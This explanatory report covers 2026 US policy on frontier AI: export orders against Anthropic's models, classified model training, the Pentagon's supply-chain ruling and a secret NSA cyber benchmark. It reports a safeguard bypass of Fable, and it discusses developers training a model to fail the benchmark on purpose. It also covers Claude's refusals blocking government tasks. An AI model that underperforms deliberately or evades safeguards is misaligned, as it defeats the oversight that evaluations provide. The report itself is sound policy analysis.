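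Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a license for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. The department had often used such letters to block chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

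The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation fits the order poorly, because the order applied to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible.

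Anthropic could not carry out the order as written because it had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality at short notice. Within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order allowed to use them.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help produce a working cyberweapon. He said that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) includes both his account and the company's.

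Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The company said the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

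Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible motive, based on a single source. Officials may have feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and could copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern with the company. Without a public explanation, outsiders could not tell whether the government was trying to prevent dangerous uses of the models or keep a rival from copying them.

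### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order's legality depends on what leaves the country when a foreigner uses an American model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers, and any access to the running model.

Weights fit export control law best because they are the technology itself. A control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company might need to fix the flaw, but not ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model.

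Some of a model's answers might also qualify as technology, which export law defines as information that people need to develop, produce or use something. Instructions for a cyberweapon could qualify if the weapon is itself under export control. However, the letter did not mention particular answers. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) that the letter also did not name any controlled item that the models would help someone make or use. If the department meant to control the models themselves, it was doing so for the first time.

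Control over all access is the hardest to justify. In 2016 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said theoretical or potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau also advised that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department did not already have that power.

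The government's best argument rests on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories have copied some of its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review counters that a programmer can sometimes work backward from an ordinary program's object code to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

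That comparison weakens the legal argument, but in practice a company that guards its weights perfectly may still lose some of their value through the answers it sells.

### How the order ended

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Three days later Lutnick sent a second letter that narrowed the restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic could again provide the model to certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic described the partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

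The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, so the version with safeguards for the general public stayed unavailable while selected organizations regained access to the stronger cybersecurity model. This makes more sense if the government wanted to give defenders a head start than if it wanted to keep the models' existence or design secret.

On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models, which ended the license requirement. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and on releases of these and future models. These commitments gave the government some influence over future models.

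The government had similar influence over OpenAI without issuing an order. At its request, OpenAI at first limited the GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers."

The table compares the 2025 rule with the original June order.

| | Rule of January 2025 | Order of June 12, 2026 |
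|---|---|---|
| What it restricted | Unpublished weights above a computing threshold | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as whole models |
| Which developers it covered | All developers within reach of US export law | Anthropic |
| Remote use by foreigners | No new restrictions | Required a license |
| Foreign employees of the developer | No license if the developer was American | Required a license |
| Explanation | Published with the rule | None in the letter |
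| What happened to it | The government dropped it before companies had to comply | The government withdrew it after 18 days |

An official who writes a classification guide must identify a specific element, give a reason and set an end date. Lutnick's letter named two products but gave no reason and applied "until further notice." Hoefer warns that a series of such letters can gradually become a general policy that the public never had a chance to discuss.

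### Openly published weights

Controls on unpublished models are less useful if anyone can download a model that is nearly as good. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense institute RUSI, raises this objection and finds that published models have sharply narrowed the gap with unpublished ones, with some approaching the best systems on cybersecurity tests. A skilled attacker with good tools can also get more from a weaker model.

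RUSI also expects restrictions to drive other countries toward published models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI program already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The June order gave countries another reason to switch by showing that foreign users could lose an American model overnight.

People often say that published models trail the best unpublished ones by a matter of months, although RUSI considers the evidence for this weak. Supporters of controls can argue that even a lead of months is valuable. One aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security was to gain time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread. It never expected to keep a given level of ability out of foreign hands permanently. In cybersecurity, defenders with early access can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good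 model. RUSI agrees that unpublished models still have an advantage in the hardest work, reasoning about how to exploit a flaw.

This reply is convincing only if defenders use the time well. Finding a flaw early does little good if the software's owners don't install a repair before the lead ends. Protection also uses up some of the lead. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up half of a three-month lead.

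The 2025 rule partly accounted for short leads, because it would have stopped controlling a model's weights once a published model caught up. If the gap were three months, a leading model's weights would have been controlled for only about that long after its release. But the rule measured the gap by combining widely used benchmarks, so control could have ended while the model was still ahead in one of the abilities that worried the government most, such as exploiting software flaws.

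## Commercial models trained on classified data

The US government also buys the models whose export it has tried to control. On June 5, 2026, a week before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed a memorandum on how military and intelligence agencies should obtain and use AI. It favors an arrangement that was already common, in which an agency buys a commercially available model and classifies only what it adds: its data, the copy of the model it trains on that data, and the tasks it gives that copy.

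### A policy of buying before building

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI from various suppliers. Where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, they may customize one or develop their own system. The memorandum also gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing procedures and close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Secrecy is one cause of that gap. Classified networks are often cut off from the internet and get new AI services later than ordinary customers do, according to Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*.

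The memorandum replaced the one from 2024 but has no equivalent of the earlier document's "critical technical artifacts." It relies on voluntary partnerships to protect companies' own technology. In these partnerships, agencies may share intelligence about threats, help to vet employees and improve the security of data centers. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days to deal with "sensitive national security issues." The public text contains no instructions about which parts of an AI project to keep secret, so any would have to be in the annex.

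Commercial models had been on secret networks for two years by then. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic announced in June 2024 that it was the first company to deploy a leading model on these networks. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American companies each received a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Agencies have reportedly used Anthropic's models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

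### Reading and retrieving secret documents

How much an agency has to classify depends on how the model gets its secret information. In the simplest case, an analyst pastes a secret report into a prompt, the text that a user gives a model, and asks for a summary. Processing the report does not change the model's weights, so the model cannot use the report in a later session unless someone supplies it again. The prompt, the summary and any stored record of the session contain secrets, but the agency can handle them like other secret documents. The analyst marks the summary with the report's classification level, and the model remains unclassified.

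An analyst who doesn't know which report to paste can use a system that searches for it. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, has three steps:

1. The system splits every document into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a user asks a question, the system converts the question in the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers.
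3. It adds those passages to the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer.

The weights don't change here either, and an agency can remove a document from the system by deleting its passages. But the search may find a passage that the user has no clearance to read, and a summary of that passage leaks classified information even though the user never sees the original.

Ron Wilcom, who works for a contractor and wrote the Federal News Network article, recommends labeling every passage with its classification level and access rules so that the system can leave out anything a user isn't allowed to see. These labels work like the paragraph markings on a paper document. A common alternative is to keep a separate collection for each classification level, but this duplicates data and loses context.

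### Training on secret documents

During fine-tuning, the computer takes one passage at a time, measures how badly the model predicts each next word, and slightly adjusts a large number of weights to reduce the error. Each document affects many weights that other documents also change, so no part of the model file corresponds to a particular paragraph. The model may later repeat some of what it learned, exactly or in other words, to someone who has never seen the source.

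Ordinary classification rules depend on people being able to separate secret passages from harmless ones, but an official cannot mark the secret portions of a model's weights or move them to an addendum. The safe course is to classify the whole model at the highest level of anything in its training data, so one Top Secret report among thousands of unclassified manuals could make the model Top Secret.

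A document that draws on several secret sources normally keeps the latest of their declassification dates. If officials apply that rule to a model, the model stays secret until its last secret source is declassified, even if the rest became public years earlier.

Mistakes are also hard to correct. If an agency discovers that it trained a model on a report it should have left out, it can't simply delete the report from the model. Researchers have developed ways to remove the influence of particular material, but they can't be certain that no trace remains. The reliable remedy is to go back to a copy from before the model was trained on the report and repeat the training without it.

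The ownership limit is less of an obstacle, because the company trains the copy for the government on the government's data.

### The Pentagon's training plan

The Pentagon had let commercial models read secret data but not learn from it, according to The Decoder. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that officials were discussing a change. AI companies would train military versions of their models on secret material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. A defense official told the magazine that this should make the models more accurate at certain tasks. The plan included several safeguards, most of which appear in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*:

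- The training would take place in a data center accredited for secret government projects, on a copy of the company's model.
- The Defense Department would continue to own the data.
- Company employees would see the data only in rare cases, and only with the right security clearance.
- The department would first test how well the models performed with unclassified data.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* names OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants. It also reports a warning from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that people across the department would share one model despite having different clearances. He was not worried about secrets reaching the public, because only the military would use these versions of the models.

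Suppose the department trained a model on reports from an informant in a foreign ministry and then gave the model to every military command. A supply officer who asked about that country's ports could receive a detail that only the informant knew. The answer would have no classification marking and cite no source, so the officer might put it in an unclassified email.

The planned safeguards control who sees the data during training, so they do little to limit what the finished model reveals to its users. Filtering the model's answers is harder than filtering retrieved documents because there is no labeled passage to leave out. The department could train a separate model for each clearance level, but each would cost money and learn from less data. Engineers could also leave the commercial model unchanged and store everything learned from the classified data in a small additional file of weights,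 which the system would load only for users with the right clearance. An official could then classify only that file, although the secrets inside it would still be mixed together.

NSPM-11 directs agencies to make customized AI available to one another where possible, and it gave them until October 3 to begin exchanging data and models across secure networks. The more people use a trained model, the more likely that some of them lack clearance for part of its training data.

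### Guidance for language models

The Pentagon had started work on rules for language models before it considered training commercial models on classified data. In August 2023 it created Task Force Lima and gave it 18 months to help the department adopt generative AI. In February 2024 the task force's commander, Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, said he could not declare the mission complete without a classification guide for large language models. His staff were also supporting a group writing government-wide guidelines, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*.

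The Pentagon closed the task force in December 2024. The Pentagon now has a guide for language models but does not publish it or its other guides, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the task force's work survived or how the guide treats weights that a company trained on secret data.

The notice that ISOO sent to all agencies on March 30, 2026, is public. Besides keeping secrets out of unapproved systems, it advises agencies to consult their technology, security and classification staff before they let an AI system handle classified information. It describes three types of system:

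- An open system keeps learning from its users and surroundings, as some chatbots do.
- A closed system stays the same until its developers change it.
- An asymmetric system takes in outside information but does not pass on what users tell it beyond a set boundary.

These types help an agency judge whether a system might retain a user's secrets and reveal them to others. They are less useful when the secrets are already in the weights. A model that a company trained on secret reports and then froze would count as closed, yet it could reveal those reports to anyone who used it. ISOO also describes closed systems as largely predictable, but a language model with fixed weights can answer the same question differently each time because text generation usually involves some randomness. The notice does not cover how to mark trained weights, or what to do when a model combines unclassified facts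 into something secret.

### Combinations that no official foresaw

The rule on compilation works only if an official notices a dangerous combination. A classification guide can list combinations of a few known documents in advance, but a language model can combine any of its sources in response to any question.

At a Pentagon symposium in February 2024, Lugo said people had asked him about this problem about five times that day. He explained that small details about operations can together reveal where a unit will be and when, and that maintenance manuals can also reveal too much when combined. Both dangers existed before AI, but Lugo thought the speed and reach of language models increased them.

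Suppose a mechanic asks a model about spare parts, and the model infers from dozens of unclassified repair records that half the aircraft at a base cannot fly, a fact that appears in no document. The mechanic has no power to classify the answer and probably has no guide that covers it. The mechanic is supposed to protect the information and send it to an official who can decide whether to classify it, but may not realize that it matters. The answer may also be wrong. Lugo doubted that anyone could trust a model's output to be truly classified, or even real, so officials would have to check it before deciding.

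Officials could avoid these decisions by classifying the whole model, but they would still have to say what damage a particular combination would cause. A model's output depends on what people ask it, so officials would have to guess at future questions. A foreign analyst can also ask a public model to combine published records, and officials could prevent that only by withholding some of those records, not by classifying the Pentagon's version of the answer.

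### Dependence on the vendor

An agency that treats the base model as off-the-shelf avoids the cost of building it and keeping its design secret, but depends on a design that another organization controls. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, assess how NSPM-11 handles this dependence. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes AI as a technology that the United States government "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from." The NSA and other agencies now have to trust companies whose training methods are trade secrets, much as Clipper chip customers had to trust a secret algorithm from the NSA.

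The contract rules in NSPM-11 are meant to limit this dependence. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade, or substantially change a system the military relies on without the government's approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they may grant exceptions for up to a year. Buying from several vendors should make it easier to replace any one of them.

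Nguyen says the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress decides what the government may do with a model. He thinks Congress should. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change from the 2024 memorandum. He also asks how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of its leading AI companies.

An agency that has downloaded the weights of an openly published model can keep using them whatever the developer does later, but it still depends on choices the developer made in training.

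### The ruling on Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned this kind of control. The company refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept a contract term that allowed "all lawful uses," according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

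Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws are worded differently, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defense statutes | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
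| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act it covers | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether the law requires a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Whether the government punished Anthropic for its opinions | Yes | No, the dispute was about a contract term |
| Decision | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the government, September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

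The government's argument in Washington depended on how Anthropic builds its models. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how the company trains Claude to follow a written constitution and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way overseas. The majority concluded that the department could not be sure Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas raised the prospect of models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

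At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust, because Anthropic might later impose new limits. Katsas pointed out that the department would still have an unpredictable model even if the company could not switch it off. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that other companies' models are just as opaque.

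Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department that dislikes a product can stop buying it without imposing a designation usually reserved for companies from hostile countries. The majority replied that the department could make a clean break instead of conducting a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude.

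By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The law firm also says Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering hostile or deceptive acts but not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). A National Law Review article also argues that the majority's reading is too broad. Under that reading, a software company that can send updates, or cut off a customer who doesn't pay, might count as a supply-chain risk.

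The government had good reason to want a model that works in the middle of an operation. But replacing Anthropic does not remove the risk of a refusal, because every developer decides during training what its model will refuse. The rule in NSPM-11 against disabling or changing a system does not fully address this risk either. It mainly helps after a company has delivered a model, and the restrictions in this case were part of Claude from the start.

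On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

Training a commercial model on secret data would make it more expensive for the Pentagon to break with the vendor later. When Hegseth acted in March, the Pentagon's secret documents were still separate from Claude, so its staff could give them to another company's model. Weights adjusted for one architecture do not fit a different one, so if the Pentagon had to give up a model it had trained on classified data, it would keep the data but have to pay for the training again.

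## The secret test for frontier models in the United States

When the Pentagon trains a commercial model on secret data, it classifies the trained copy. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, instead covers models that companies build and sell to the public and that contain no government secrets. The government classifies the test it uses to identify the models most capable of cyberattacks. It can do so under the ownership limit on classification because it writes the test itself.

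### How the order works

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities." The order doesn't list these capabilities, but they presumably include finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. By the same deadline, the agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model."

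The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that takes part can do the following:

1. It asks the government whether a model still in development is covered.
2. If so, it gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. It works with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

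The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although many accounts place them before the public release. A model could go through a month of government access and then a limited release with no maximum length set by the order. The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials still have doubts after the 30 days.

The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. The phrase could mean setting the threshold or judging whether a particular model meets it. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) takes it to mean designating models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the Director both sets the threshold and applies it.

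The order uses the word "classified" only once, in front of "benchmarking process." Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. But the order does not classify the framework, the choice of partners or a separate clearinghouse for software flaws, which the government later named GOLD EAGLE.

Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so nobody has a right to see one. A developer whose staff lack security clearances may never learn why the NSA designated its model. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. The European Union, by contrast, publishes its criteria, so a developer can compare its training computation with the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

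### The withheld framework

The White House confirmed that the framework had met its August 1 deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had read them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials briefed a handful of companies on August 4 and told them the framework would stay private.

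OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already read a draft and sent joint comments, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. The public learned from *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) that the review would not cover cheaper open models.

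The White House at first treated the framework as unclassified but still defended withholding it, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's objection that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, and which customers could have them, without outside oversight.

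The government first released 132 pages with almost everything redacted, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reproduces in part. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the trusted partners and the legal authority for the program. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of what it withheld:

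- the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order dated May 24, which the government cited as its record of the legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners

According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but still withheld the key documents.

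One of the exemptions it claimed for the framework covers national security and applies only to properly classified information. Either an official classified at least part of the framework after the White House had treated it as unclassified, or the White House had described it wrongly. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, if a senior official directs the decision. In its letter, the government warns of "grave damage" to national security, which is not the wording of the standard for Secret or Top Secret.

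Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6. Judges usually accept a plausible account of harm, so the government may well win. But the document is only seven pages long, so it more likely describes a procedure than a set of cyber tests. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported before the August briefing that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

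### The end of public test reports

Until June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit of the Commerce Department that tests new models, published some of its findings. Then officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal reported this in an article that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

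The report of the instruction relies on unnamed people, but the halt in publishing is well established. The Associated Press found in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the AP article carried by ABC News, adds that the center had no permanent leader and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the staff to report to it informally.

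The center still tests models, according to two sources in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The executive order neither required it to stop publishing nor classified its earlier work.

Some government findings still reach the public through Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they tested their models, and those for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK's AI Security Institute but none found by the American center. The framework might end this by preventing companies from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still raised that possibility in October.

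### What is known of the reviews

The government was influencing releases before the framework existed. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The first of the withheld messages about trusted partners dates from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited release. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. By early August roughly 100 organizations had early access to restricted models, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The government had not published its criteria for choosing them.

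In September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive." CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies don't have to disclose whether they took part, and neither they nor the government has to release the results, so there may have been other reviews that nobody has mentioned.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), a December Axios article, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. According to the article, the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models," and the government also asked for a pause in some cryptography research.

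VandeHei names none of the models and gives no source for that sentence. The "several" may include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department restricted in June, and GPT-5.6. If so, the claim adds little to what was already known. If it refers to other models, the government has blocked or delayed products the public has never heard of.

The claim also conflicts with the White House's position in July. According to the Greek news site reporter.gr, an official told CNBC that the government does not approve or reject releases and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models. Both accounts could be accurate if officials make requests and companies agree to them.

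### Why a test might need to be secret

A detailed list of cyber tests would show attackers which abilities worry the government most and which ones it doesn't check. Some of the tests might involve unpatched software flaws or the NSA's own attack methods, which the government could classify in any case. A Semafor opinion column also argues that the review is really meant to give the government a head start on new means of attack and defense, which it would want to keep private.

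Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test questions, either deliberately or by collecting them from the internet with other training data. The score of a model trained on them would partly measure memory. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, wrote about a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, although the strongest models showed little or no drop.

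Developers want a high score on most AI tests, but a high score on the NSA's test leads to government review and perhaps a delay, so a developer might prefer a low one. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is probably the best argument for keeping the questions secret. But the review is voluntary, so a developer that wants to avoid it can choose not to submit the model.

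Organizations that run ordinary AI tests often keep the questions secret too, but they usually publish much of the rest of the test. The table compares the two common arrangements with what is known about the NSA's benchmark.

| | Public test set | Ordinary private test set | NSA benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Public | Public | Public only in general terms |
| Questions | Public | Secret, often with a few public samples | Secret |
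| Scoring method | Public | Usually public | Secret |
| Results | Published, and others can try to reproduce them | Usually published | Shared when officials consider it appropriate |
| Who can look for mistakes | Anyone | The tester and people it chooses | Officials and people they choose |
| Main weakness | Models may have trained on the questions | Outsiders have to trust the tester | Outsiders have to trust the tester without seeing the results |

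A private test is fair only if nobody being tested has seen it in advance. In January 2025 the research organization Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and answers. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, but outsiders could not check whether it kept that agreement.

These practices are a reason to classify the questions. They are a much weaker reason to hide the threshold, because a developer who doesn't know the questions can't measure how close its model is to the threshold. They are no reason to hide a seven-page procedure, because a developer couldn't use it to train a model to pass or fail.

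### Objections and replies

No outsider can check a secret test for mistakes. If the NSA's benchmark omits an important kind of attack, independent researchers won't notice. The Skipjack cipher had the same problem in the 1990s, when five invited reviewers examined it in place of the whole field. The Semafor column plays down the secrecy but observes that the United States has no secret safety tests for cars or medicines. The Associated Press notes that federal crash testers publish their data.

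According to the column, the government has no real safety standard to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. That may be true, but customers could still mistake the review for a certificate. De Mooy expects companies will be able to say their models successfully completed it.

Another objection is that secrecy helps the largest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains. More than 25 organizations from the left and right made this argument in September when they asked the White House to publish it, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. Semafor reports a related worry that companies may stay out of a program they know so little about.

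The government could answer that the framework covers only the most advanced proprietary models, so most of the excluded companies don't need to read it. Any developer can also ask whether its model is covered, but by then it may already have spent a great deal of money on the model. De Mooy argues that developers should be able to predict the answer before they finish training.

Critics with quite different politics have made the most serious charge against the voluntary review, that it works as a licensing system. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime," and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same argument in June. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could secretly favor a company he had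 invested in, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

The administration can reply that the order rules out mandatory licensing, and can cite its own statement that companies make the decisions. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the June restrictions on Anthropic may have been justified. It wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, but with public disclosure and court review.

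The critics are probably right about the practical effect. A company that declines the review breaks no rule, but it knows that in June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, citing national security without publishing its criteria. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a request to limit GPT-5.6. It may have had reasons besides fear of a similar order, but the request would have been hard to refuse. An informal request is also harder to challenge than a formal denial, which would at least identify a decision and its legal basis.

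De Mooy proposes that the NSA keep its tests secret but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review. She notes that for decades the government published which encryption key lengths and computer speeds its export rules restricted, but kept its methods of assessment classified. Developers would receive written reasons and could appeal. A model could go on sale once the time limit passed, unless the government named a law that allowed it to continue the restriction. The public would receive annual statistics and prompt notice of any restriction.

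Even the outcome of a review can be sensitive, since foreign spies may learn from it which company's model is most worth stealing. But developers often publicize this information themselves, as Anthropic did when it announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April. Annual totals that named no models would reveal even less.

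## Encryption weaknesses found by AI in 2026

Under the June 2026 order on frontier models, the government keeps a test secret. Later that year, officials and AI companies had to decide what to do with discoveries that could themselves be dangerous. On November 30, Anthropic published what its models had found about lattice cryptography, a type of encryption companies have only recently begun to use. Two days later, US officials revealed that AI companies had also told them privately about weaknesses in encryption already in use. Neither the companies nor the government released the details of those weaknesses.

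### The results that Anthropic published

Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve. In 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand such machines. Two of the standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are repeating grids of points that can have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on a key and ML-DSA to sign messages. Both rely on structured lattices, whose regular patterns allow shorter keys but might also help an attacker.

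Anthropic released four papers with machine-checked proofs, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind both standards faster than earlier methods, but only when the keys are far longer than anyone uses. Anthropic explained in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), that the algorithm is much slower than existing methods with keys of practical length. An attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

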